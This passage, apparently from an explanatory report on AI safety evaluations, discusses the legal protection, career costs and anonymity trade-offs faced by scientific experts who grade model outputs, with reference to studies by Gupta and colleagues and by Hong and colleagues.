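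Legal help depends on who employs the expert. The US Justice Department can represent federal employees sued over their official work, but it does not defend them against federal criminal charges, which would include the most serious export-control and secrecy cases. A freelance grader has only the protection in the contract, which could include an indemnity clause obliging the developer to pay for a lawyer and any damages. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues mention indemnity, legal advice or counselling for their experts. Contracts are usually private, so some experts may have all three, but a scientist considering the work can't find out from the published accounts.

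Secret work can also hold back a career. A biologist who spends two years grading model outputs may have no papers to show a university, even if the grading changed how a company released its model. American weapons laboratories partly solve this with classified journals, in which colleagues with security clearances review each other's research, but university hiring committees can't read them.

Naming experts publicly gives them something to put on a CV, but it also lets spies and harassers know whom to approach. Hong and colleagues name the ten members of their advisory board and the three people who judged whether participants had attended enough sessions, while Gupta and colleagues do not name their graders. Developers could let each expert choose whether to be named, and an institute such as AISI could confirm an anonymous expert's contribution in a confidential letter to a future employer.
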